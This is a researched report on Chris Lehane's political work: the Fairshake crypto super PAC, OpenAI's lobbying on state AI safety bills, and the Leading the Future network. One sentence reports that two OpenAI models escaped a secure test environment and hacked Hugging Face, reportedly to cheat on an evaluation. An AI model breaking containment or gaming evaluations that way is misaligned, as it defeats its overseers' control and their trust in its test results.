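# Chris Lehane, the Fairshake super PAC, OpenAI's policy strategy and Leading the Future

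## Lehane, Coinbase and the Fairshake super PAC, 2023–2024

Chris Lehane is an American political strategist who worked in the Clinton White House and ran policy at the home-rental company Airbnb. He has been an executive at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2024 and leads its global affairs. He is also a director of Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange and the largest donor to Fairshake, the crypto industry's network of election committees. In August 2025 a similar network, Leading the Future, began working for the AI industry. The two networks share a major funder, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a senior operative, Josh Vlasto. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a main funder of Leading the Future. Because of these ties, news stories often mention Fairshake, OpenAI and Leading the Future together, usually with Lehane as the link between them, though how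 closely he connects them depends partly on what he did for the crypto industry.

### Career before crypto

Coinbase's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the company's annual meeting, outlines Lehane's career. In the 1990s he was a special assistant counsel to President Clinton and press secretary to Vice President Al Gore. From 2001 to 2015 he was a partner at the consultancy Fabiani & Lehane. He led Airbnb's policy and communications from September 2015 to March 2022, then became chief strategy officer of Haun Ventures, a crypto venture capital firm. He left for OpenAI in April 2024.

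Lehane carried a combative approach from these jobs into his later work. The journalist Issie Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, describes him working to discredit Clinton's investigators during the Monica Lewinsky scandal and credits him with the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy." In 2012 he co-wrote *Masters of Disaster*, a book with ten "commandments" of damage control, the seventh of which is "Respond with Overwhelming Force." He explained the idea in a talk at Amherst College, saying that people who attack you should pay "some type of price," at the least by having the public learn who they are and what they stand to gain.

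Airbnb's opponents were mostly local, because cities were writing housing rules that threatened its business. In Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, an unnamed person who worked with Lehane at Airbnb said of the approach, "The goal was intimidation." This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the published advice.

### Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress and caps what individuals may give. A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). It may not contribute to candidates and may make only "independent expenditures," meaning spending on messages that call for a particular candidate's election or defeat and are produced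 without any candidate's or party's involvement. Two 2010 court rulings, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*, allowed such committees on the reasoning that independent spending does not create a risk of corruption.

Critics doubt that super PACs are independent of campaigns. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules, describes illegal coordination as common in its guide *PACs, Super PACs and More* and notes that the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has never fined a super PAC for it.

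A super PAC must disclose its donors, but a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code, does not have to. A 501(c)(4) may campaign in elections so long as that is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). Many people take this to mean that campaigning must account for less than half of its spending. It may also give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit but not the people who funded it.

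### The Coinbase roles

Coinbase named Lehane to its new Global Advisory Council on May 12, 2023, while he was at Haun Ventures. The Block's *Coinbase fills new advisory council with former US lawmakers* (2023) reported that the company was then in a bitter dispute with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, and had announced a drive for pro-crypto policy in all 435 congressional districts. The other founding members were a former Republican senator, Patrick Toomey, two former Democratic congressmen, Tim Ryan and Sean Patrick Maloney, and the pollster John Anzalone. Coinbase's announcement, reprinted in Markets Media's *Coinbase Establishes Global Advisory Council* (2023), mentioned strategic advice and working with regulators but not elections.

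Lehane joined Coinbase's board in July 2024, about three months after he joined OpenAI. Coinbase wanted him to "provide strategic counsel" to its leadership, according to Blockworks' *Crypto Hiring*. He was both an OpenAI executive and a Coinbase director throughout the autumn 2024 election campaign. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, was already on the board, as were three other people who had given to Fairshake: Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, and the investors Fred Ehrsam and Fred Wilson.

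Lehane appears to still hold his Coinbase board seat. In April 2026 the company nominated him for another term, until the 2027 annual meeting. Shareholders elected all nine nominees on June 16, according to Guavy's *Coinbase Shareholders Elect New Board Amid Stability and Continuity* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing. The Block's *Anthony Armstrong, former CFO at Elon Musk's xAI and X, joins Coinbase* (2026) reported that the board grew from nine members to ten in September, which is consistent with all nine having stayed.

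### How Fairshake worked

Fairshake registered with the FEC on March 23, 2023, more than four months after the 2022 midterms, according to ProPublica's *Fairshake STATEMENT OF ORGANIZATION Filings*. At least one later account places Lehane's crypto campaign in those midterms, which cannot be right for Fairshake. FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake* accordingly gives no figure for 2022 spending.

Most of the money came at the end of that first year. On December 18, Fairshake (2023) announced that it and its affiliates would report $78 million for the final quarter. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described the money as partly meant to "detoxify" crypto's image in campaign fundraising. That image had suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, who was a prolific political donor before FTX collapsed in 2022. The consumer group Public Citizen recounts in *Cryptobros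 United* (2024) that prosecutors alleged tens of millions of dollars of his donations were illegal, but later dropped the campaign finance charge.

A few donors supplied most of Fairshake's funds. LittleSis' *Fairshake*, a page in a database of political connections, puts Coinbase's gifts through December 2024 at $93.5 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $33.5 million each, the payments company Ripple gave $45 million, and the trading business Jump Crypto gave $25 million. Together, these gifts come to roughly $230 million, nearly 90% of the $260.1 million that the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) lists as Fairshake's total receipts for 2023 and 2024. The big gifts also came close together. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, a page on a website that tracks the crypto industry's election spending, dates $25 million from Ripple to May 15, 2024, and about the same amount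 from both Coinbase and the Andreessen Horowitz partners to May 30.

Fairshake spent some of this money itself and passed much of the rest to two sister committees. Defend American Jobs backs Republicans, and Protect Progress backs Democrats. Follow the Crypto's *Defend American Jobs* lists $59.1 million from donors, including $54.6 million from Fairshake, and its *Protect Progress* lists $36.7 million, including $31.7 million from Fairshake. Citation Needed, the newsletter and research project that runs Follow the Crypto, says the party split let the network take part in both parties' primaries while presenting itself as nonpartisan. Citation Needed also lists an affiliated group, the Cedar Innovation Foundation, that does not have to disclose its donors.

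| Committee | Candidates it backs | Registered | Independent expenditures, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Both parties | March 23, 2023 | $40.7 million |
| Defend American Jobs | Republicans | March 29, 2023 | $57.8 million |
| Protect Progress | Democrats | August 18, 2023 | $34.5 million |

The spending column, which uses FEC figures, adds up to $133.0 million, the best single number for what the network spent on the 2024 elections. The three committees' combined receipts would overstate spending because they count transfers between the committees twice and because Fairshake still had $64.2 million in the bank at the end of the year.

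The advertisements were rarely about crypto. Transformer reported that one called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from the drug and oil industries. According to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles*, a former Coinbase employee said the aim was to threaten politicians' reelection, not to teach voters how crypto works.

### The Ohio Senate race

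Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and crypto skeptic, chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was up for reelection in Ohio in 2024. Fortune (2024) listed the race among those the industry was trying to sway. His Republican opponent was Bernie Moreno, a luxury car dealer.

Fairshake sent Defend American Jobs $20 million on August 8 and another $15 million on September 5. On September 12, Defend American Jobs (2024) reported to the FEC a single media purchase of $7.6 million in support of Moreno, which brought its spending on the race to $27.3 million. The final figure was $40,134,927, according to Follow the Crypto's *Ohio Senate election*. By comparison, the same page lists $71,400 in more direct contributions supporting Moreno from people and companies linked to the industry.

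The committee reported all of the $40 million as support for Moreno and none as opposition to Brown, though accounts of the race often describe it as money spent against Brown, which was fairly the aim. Molly White writes in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that the advertisements promised manufacturing jobs and a tougher line on illegal immigration. They did not argue about crypto policy. White founded the tracker and is a persistent critic of the industry.

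Brown lost what Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called the most expensive Senate race in Ohio's history. The site partly credited crypto money for the Republicans' new majority. The $40 million in crypto spending probably helped Moreno, but it is unclear whether Brown would have won without it. WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, spent far more opposing Moreno, $72.3 million according to ProPublica's *Win Senate Independent Expenditures*, and Donald Trump carried the state on the same day.

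This may not have mattered much for the purpose of frightening other politicians. Transformer found that Fairshake won almost all the races it entered, and judged that it "likely" persuaded many other politicians to go easy on crypto. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen argued in August 2024 that rewarding friends and punishing opponents was an old corporate strategy. He thought it was new for an industry to raise so much directly from companies while "openly using that political war chest as a looming threat (or reward)."

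The deterrent effect is a reasonable inference, but it is hard to confirm because senators don't have to disclose why they say less about crypto. There is also some later evidence against it. White points to two Illinois Democrats, Juliana Stratton and La Shawn Ford, who publicly attacked the industry's spending against them in 2026 and won their primaries anyway. However, Fairshake still has large reserves. Fairshake (2026) reported $125.8 million in hand at the end of May.

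### Lehane's part in Fairshake

Published accounts differ on how much of this was Lehane's work. White writes that he "helped establish" Fairshake. Lapowsky goes further, describing Lehane as "setting up" the super PAC and calling it "the pro-crypto PAC he started." The earlier Transformer article says only that he was behind "much of Coinbase's political work" at the time. These accounts are not fully independent, because both Transformer articles draw on an October 2024 New Yorker profile, although Lapowsky also interviewed 18 people.

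Of these descriptions, "helped establish" is about the strongest that the public evidence supports, and even that rests on reporting rather than a filing. Coinbase announced Lehane's advisory role seven weeks after Fairshake registered and about six months before the company's first listed gift to the PAC, on November 3, 2023. He joined Coinbase's board after the company gave Fairshake $25 million in May 2024. The company's biography of him does not mention Fairshake, and the tracker's list of named donors includes neither Lehane nor Haun Ventures. None of this rules out a founding role, since he was already working in the crypto industry when the committee registered.

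Some of the best evidence that Lehane played a large role comes from Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, who told Lapowsky that crypto "was on the brink of extinction in the US" before Lehane "helped us flip DC on its head." Her published remarks do not mention Fairshake by name, and Coinbase had an obvious interest in the outcome, but she was speaking on the record as a senior executive at Fairshake's largest donor. Her account is also the industry's defense of the campaign, which is that it was fighting regulators who threatened its survival in the United States. Coinbase was certainly under pressure in 2023, when Armstrong was exploring further expansion overseas. A friend and former colleague offered Lapowsky a more personal defense, saying that Lehane has to decide that a cause matters to him and fits his values before he fights that hard.

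## Lehane's policy strategy at OpenAI, 2024–2026

Lehane first worked for OpenAI as a consultant. When the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Lehane advised Altman through the crisis, which ended with Altman's return. Lapowsky reports that Lehane then joined the staff as vice president of public works and was running global policy by August 2024. He is now chief global affairs officer.

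He replaced Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official who had led OpenAI's outreach to policymakers after the release of ChatGPT. An unnamed former employee told Lapowsky that the company moved Makanju to a less prominent role against her will. OpenAI declined to discuss personnel.

Under Makanju, OpenAI had publicly asked for regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed requiring a license for companies that develop large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Licensing is a strong form of control because a government can refuse to grant a license. Altman has since backed away from the idea, but it is unclear whether Lehane played any part in that.

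### SB 1047 and complaints from staff

OpenAI's first big fight over a state law concerned SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered "frontier" models, the largest and most capable AI systems. According to a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and assess its risks, subject to outside audits, before releasing it. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state agency to oversee the field.

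Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's opposition in a letter to Wiener dated August 21, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Kwon argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle national security risks and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His criticism is close to fair, since Kwon objected mostly to state enforcement and said little against the rules themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

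OpenAI told Lapowsky that it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took the policy role. This may well be true, but the dates are close. Lehane had the role by the month in which Kwon sent the letter, and he had been an executive at OpenAI since the spring. It is unknown what, if anything, he contributed to the company's position.

Some employees disagreed with the company. In early September 2024, a group of them signed an open letter supporting the bill, after Kwon told staff they were free to do so. The former employee compared the policy team to "a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported." Miles Brundage, a longtime policy researcher, left that October over limits on what he could publish. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, later left, complaining that his team was turning into an advocacy arm.

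The former employee said Lehane's growing influence was one reason some safety-focused staff left. This is one anonymous account, and neither Brundage nor Cunningham blames Lehane in the remarks Lapowsky reports. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company relies on technical staff in forming its policies. She also credited Lehane with pushing to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former Biden administration economist, as chief economist.

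### Preemption and the ten-year moratorium

In early 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI requested preemption, a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, the company proposed that AI companies voluntarily share data with the federal government in return for relief from "781 and counting" AI-related bills in the states.

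Lehane described a similar bargain in Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Companies that chose to have a federal institute test their models would gain protection from liability under state AI laws. He said states were treating AI like social media, while OpenAI saw it as closer to electricity.

Republicans in Congress then tried to use that year's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* reports that the moratorium would have lasted ten years and that the effort has failed repeatedly. OpenAI's request to the White House also sought to preempt state rules, but in return for testing, whereas the moratorium would have required nothing of companies. The request alone doesn't show that OpenAI lobbied for the moratorium.

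### SB 53 and the subpoenas

In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. It dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models, and relied mainly on transparency. Large developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In July the Assembly committee proposed adding yearly outside audits, starting in 2030.

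While the bill was pending, Lehane wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025, asking California to treat AI developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it was already working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. Lehane's proposal would therefore have let OpenAI satisfy California's rules with commitments it had already made.

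PYMNTS, a business news site, interpreted the letter as a reversal. In its view, OpenAI saw the states as the quicker way to uniform rules now that the moratorium had failed. This is partly right, since Lehane was asking a state to act, but he wanted it to defer to federal and European arrangements.

Legislators removed the audit requirement in September, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and Newsom signed the bill later that month. The final law applies to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that these companies must disclose most serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

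OpenAI now counts itself among SB 53's supporters, but Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company lobbied against the bill. In a statement quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *The U.S.’s biggest state by population and economy passed four AI transparency bills*, Lehane said that America "leads best with clear, nationwide rules, not a patchwork." He later posted that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53," and by September 2026 he was listing it among the laws the company "has supported." OpenAI has supported the law since it passed, but Lehane's description leaves out the company's earlier opposition.

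The "worked to improve" post angered Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. Encode had also opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, filing a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, OpenAI's estranged co-founder, had brought against the company. OpenAI responded to such opposition by serving subpoenas on the leaders of several nonprofits. A sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena for documents on any communications he had had with Musk, including about SB 53.

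Calvin called this an attempt to intimidate the bill's advocates and denied that Musk funds Encode. Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk has funded in the past. This indirect link may explain why OpenAI's lawyers asked about Musk, but it is a weaker reason for asking about a state safety bill in a case about corporate structure.

OpenAI says its legal team, not Lehane, runs discovery, and Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation." People who know Lehane told Lapowsky that the approach fits his advice about exposing who is behind an attack, but that is weak evidence that he ordered the subpoenas. OpenAI also sent sweeping document requests to the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The family's lawyer thinks the requests look like Lehane's work but has no evidence of it, and OpenAI denies that he was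 involved.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The bill placed duties only on model developers and gave them 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* suggested that it might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's SB 53 had.

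But Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the bill to resemble SB 53 closely and signed it in December 2025. Lehane praised her on LinkedIn for harmonizing the two laws. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, an interview with Lehane published in May 2026, Calvin says OpenAI weakened the act largely by pressing Hochul to follow California.

Lehane told Politico that he and OpenAI's other lobbyists had particular success in shaping both laws through the governors. His account comes closest to his critics' on this point, though he didn't claim to have weakened either law. He called governors' offices the place "where the proverbial buck stops" and said that Newsom and Hochul worried about driving away AI business. Newsom's spokesperson rejected any suggestion that one company had outsized influence, and Hochul's office did not respond.

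### The child-safety measure and the January 2026 agenda

In the fall of 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure on AI and child safety. OpenAI later introduced a less extensive rival measure. Critics thought the company wanted to force both sides into an expensive and confusing contest, and Common Sense called OpenAI's measure a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo."

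The two sides merged their proposals on January 9, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). The joint measure centered on age checks and parental controls. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense and has known Lehane for years, called it the strongest youth AI safety measure in the country. Asked about his group's earlier attack, he told Lapowsky, "We said what we said. Period." Other child-safety groups criticized the joint measure.

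Bourgeois said that Lehane led the decision to file the competing measure, and that he did so out of urgency about protecting children. The merger is consistent with her explanation, but equally consistent with using a rival measure to gain leverage over Common Sense. Both motives could have been present.

Ten days after the merger, Lehane published an agenda for candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reports that he proposed free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker of productivity gains from technology, age verification for children and the promotion of public-benefit corporate structures. Jones thought the agenda went further than most AI companies had been willing to go in public. Few of the proposals would constrain how OpenAI builds its models, and free access to AI tools would suit OpenAI, which sells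 them.

### Two bills in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI testified for an Illinois bill to limit AI developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that the bill would have lapsed if Congress passed overlapping legislation. OpenAI's witness, Caitlin Niedermeyer, also called for a single federal framework.

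OpenAI later dropped its support. By June it was saying that liability rules should not give companies "blanket safe harbors."

In May OpenAI endorsed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, which combined the California and New York requirements with mandatory third-party audits. Calvin was surprised, because he had expected the company to push for a version without audits. He told Politico that OpenAI's earlier state lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard," while its approach in Illinois looked "more like a deliberate reset." His assessment is good evidence that OpenAI's position had changed, since the company had subpoenaed him and he had little reason to favor it.

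### How reverse federalism works

Lehane calls the state campaign "reverse federalism." OpenAI encourages several large states to pass nearly identical laws. Companies that operate nationwide have to follow those laws, so the shared terms become a national standard in practice. Congress can then write the same terms into federal law. Lehane told Politico that he took the idea from data privacy, where tech lobbyists won similar laws in many states while Congress passed nothing.

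Privacy advocates consider that precedent a warning, because many of those laws did not let people sue over violations. Lehane answers that OpenAI wants relatively strong rules this time, partly to reverse growing public opposition to AI. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists the elements he thinks states should copy: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warns that going much further could lead to "policy creep" and says states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

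The last step is preemption, which OpenAI spelled out in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposes that Congress pass a federal law built on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and then override state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI (2026) repeated the position the next day in a broader policy agenda, which also covered youth safety, worker training and a commitment that its data centers would not raise other people's electricity prices.

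Reverse federalism is mostly a new way for OpenAI to pursue a goal it already had. Kwon asked for federal rules instead of a state patchwork in 2024, and the company asked for preemption in 2025 and again in 2026. Lehane says that a national framework is the aim and that he would rather "wave a magic wand" and get one from Congress.

OpenAI has become willing to accept more regulation. In 2025 it offered voluntary testing in exchange for relief from hundreds of state bills. Under the June 2026 plan, testing would eventually become mandatory for the most capable models, large developers would undergo yearly audits, and preemption would cover only frontier safety. States would keep control of matters such as youth protection and energy.

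The plan is still much weaker than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023. CAISI could evaluate a model and recommend changes but could not block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI's consistent concern is who writes the rules, or "who holds the pen." She notes that OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future, which spends heavily to get a national framework that would override state rules. Her argument fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act well, since OpenAI opposed SB 53, the RAISE Act was rewritten to match it, and OpenAI then adopted both as models. It fits SB 315 less well, because OpenAI accepted audits in that bill that its critics expected it to resist.

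### Asking California for tougher rules

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

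A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The company therefore had new evidence that the law was too weak, and a damaged reputation to repair.

Darren Kimura, a technology executive, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle with the cost. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Lehane has since argued that frontier rules should apply only to a few well-resourced laboratories. This would spare start-ups but wouldn't help a rival just large enough to be covered.

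Lehane (2026) went further on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for mandatory national safety requirements and said that shared standards should determine when AI development slows or stops. He also endorsed four more California bills: two on independent safety assessors and AI auditors, one to protect children who use companion chatbots, and one to require screening of gene-synthesis orders. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and said that the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed the company's position.

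These endorsements were smaller concessions than they might seem, because all four bills had already passed the legislature. Legislators had also narrowed at least one child-safety bill, apparently the chatbot bill Lehane endorsed, by limiting when families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* says that Altman had lobbied the governor on the bill, but it is unclear whether he influenced the change.

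### "2028: The AI Election"

On November 2, 2026, the day before the midterms, Politico published a memo by Lehane about the next presidential race. The version in OpenAI's newsletter, *2028* (Lehane, 2026), compares that race to the 1932 election, when Franklin Roosevelt offered a new social contract after industrialization had upended American life. Lehane wants a candidate to do the same for AI by finding a "third path" between letting it advance without speed limits and leaving it in the hands of "a self-appointed elite."

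Lehane's five questions for candidates cover safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China, according to *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026). On safety and human control, he insists that AI is a tool without a soul or feelings and that humans must stay in charge.

In the sharpest passage, Lehane imagines Democratic candidates raising their hands for a moratorium on building data centers, and the US losing its AI lead to China months later. He writes that this "could well be the 2028 version" of the 2002 Iraq War vote. He also says that OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Foreign accounts may well be spreading that message, but that doesn't make the concern foreign or false. OpenAI depends on new data centers, so it would be among the first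 companies hurt by a moratorium.

Lehane supports his case with polls, some of which he ran himself. He reports that 65% of voters said AI was important to their choices in 2026, and that voters prefer, by 25 points, a candidate who leads their party on AI policy to one who follows it. He also reports that 66% of voters support continued AI development, while 24% want a pause. The 66% includes the 53% of voters who want stronger safeguards and oversight. By his figures, about 77% of voters want either tighter controls or a pause, and only about 13% want development to continue without stronger safeguards.

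## How Leading the Future was set up and what Lehane did

Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, the month after the Senate dropped the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (2025), OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium. The group's press release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity as supporters, but not OpenAI.

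The group planned to support candidates of both parties who favored rapid AI development and to oppose those who did not, starting with the 2026 midterms. On its website, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025), the group said it wanted to build "enduring infrastructure" as well as win elections. It also called for a national framework for AI, a phrase that NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site, described as an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws. That description was fair at the time, since the group and its nonprofit ran a $10 million campaign for preemption of state laws in 2025.

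Leading the Future began work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. An unnamed person familiar with the group's development said it would focus on states passing laws that might slow AI and on counties that restrict building AI infrastructure, according to the Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025). Lehane now proposes the AI laws of New York, California and Illinois as models for a federal law, though the overlap may only mean that the most important bills were in those states.

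Two consultants, one from each party, lead the group. Zac Moffatt runs Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo. He had also been a Fairshake spokesperson since 2023 (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*). His short biography in the launch announcement left that out.

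### Money announced and money received

Published totals for Leading the Future differ widely. The larger ones come from the network's own announcements and the smaller ones from its FEC filings.

| Date | Total the network announced | Contributions the lead committee had received |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than $100 million "committed" | $25.1 million |
| January 2026 | $125 million | $50.1 million, through December |
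| April 2026 | More than $140 million | $75.1 million, through March |

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists only five donors for 2025. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million on August 22, which the filing attributes equally to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12, and Perplexity gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. This was the only money the committee raised that quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

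The lead committee appears to have received no contributions since. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's finances, still puts the committee's total for the election cycle at $75.1 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, confirm that the committee reported no new donations in the third quarter.

Part of the gap between the announcements and the filings arises because the announced totals include affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The affiliated super PACs raised little from outside donors, though. Conway gave $500,000 to one, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to another. Including these gifts, the network's disclosed federal contributions total about $75.9 million. Citation Needed gives a combined total of $80.8 million, which seems to double-count $5 million that Leading the Future passed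 to an affiliate.

Some of the remaining money probably went to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4). At the end of 2025 the network said it had $70 million in cash, while its three super PACs reported about $50 million, so the nonprofit presumably held the other $20 million. That still leaves more than $50 million of the announced $125 million unexplained. Build American AI was only preparing its first big advertising campaign in late October, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), so it is unlikely to have spent that much by the end of the year. The announced total therefore probably included pledges.

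Pledges would also explain the $100 million "committed" at the launch, which matches two $25 million gifts from the Andreessen Horowitz founders and two from the Brockmans. The founders have made both of their gifts, but Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Greg Brockman has dropped plans for a second.

The best figure for what the network's federal super PACs have received from outside donors is therefore about $76 million. The filings cannot show how much Build American AI raised. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, but this doesn't fit the committee's filing, which shows that it paid out only $11.0 million that year, including $10 million to other political committees.

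### Comparison with Fairshake

Leading the Future is built much like Fairshake, with a lead committee funding one super PAC for each party.

| Part | Fairshake | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Lead committee | Fairshake | Leading the Future |
| Republican arm | Defend American Jobs | American Mission |
| Democratic arm | Protect Progress | Think Big |
| Affiliated nonprofit | Cedar Innovation Foundation | Build American AI |
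| Andreessen and Horowitz's gifts | $67 million through 2024 | $50 million |
| Other large donors | Coinbase, Ripple, Jump Crypto | Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Vlasto's position | Spokesman and media strategist | Co-leader |
| Election spending | $133.0 million in 2023–24 | $37.6 million in 2025–26 |

The founders acknowledged some of this. Vlasto told the Washington Post that Leading the Future could have success in Washington similar to Fairshake's, and the Wall Street Journal reported at the launch that the group hoped to emulate Fairshake. The founders' announcement described the mix of super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups and plans to score legislators on AI. Moore notes that a Coinbase-founded group had scored candidates on crypto. But the announcement did not mention Fairshake, and Vlasto was talking about Fairshake's results, not its harsh advertising.

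The two networks are also funded differently, which matters for judging who controls them. Andreessen and Horowitz supplied about a quarter of Fairshake's receipts for 2023 and 2024. They have supplied about two-thirds of the disclosed money in Leading the Future's network, and almost all of the rest of that money came from the Brockmans. Fairshake's largest donor was a company in the industry it defended, whereas Perplexity is the only AI company listed as giving to Leading the Future in its own name.

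Leading the Future also leaves the campaigning to its affiliates, while Fairshake did some of its own. Think Big has spent $18.7 million and American Mission $16.3 million. A third affiliate, Building the Future, backs candidates who favor data centers. It began advertising in mid-October 2026 and has spent $2.5 million. The crypto network has no obvious counterpart to it.

The network spent all of its reported opposition money, $8.2 million, against Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher by just over 4,000 votes, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI regulation, had warned at the launch that lawmakers would stay quiet if they knew there was "$100m waiting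 to fund attack ads." The Bores race may have had that effect on other legislators, but Hashim and Irwin note that Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Hashim and Irwin argue that Leading the Future's network, like Fairshake, courted donors from both parties and then drove some away with partisan spending. Conway gave Fairshake $500,000 but broke with it in August 2024, when it bought advertisements for Sherrod Brown's Republican opponent. He gave the same amount to Leading the Future's network, and by October 2026 an aide was saying that he regretted the donation.

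### Lehane's part in the launch

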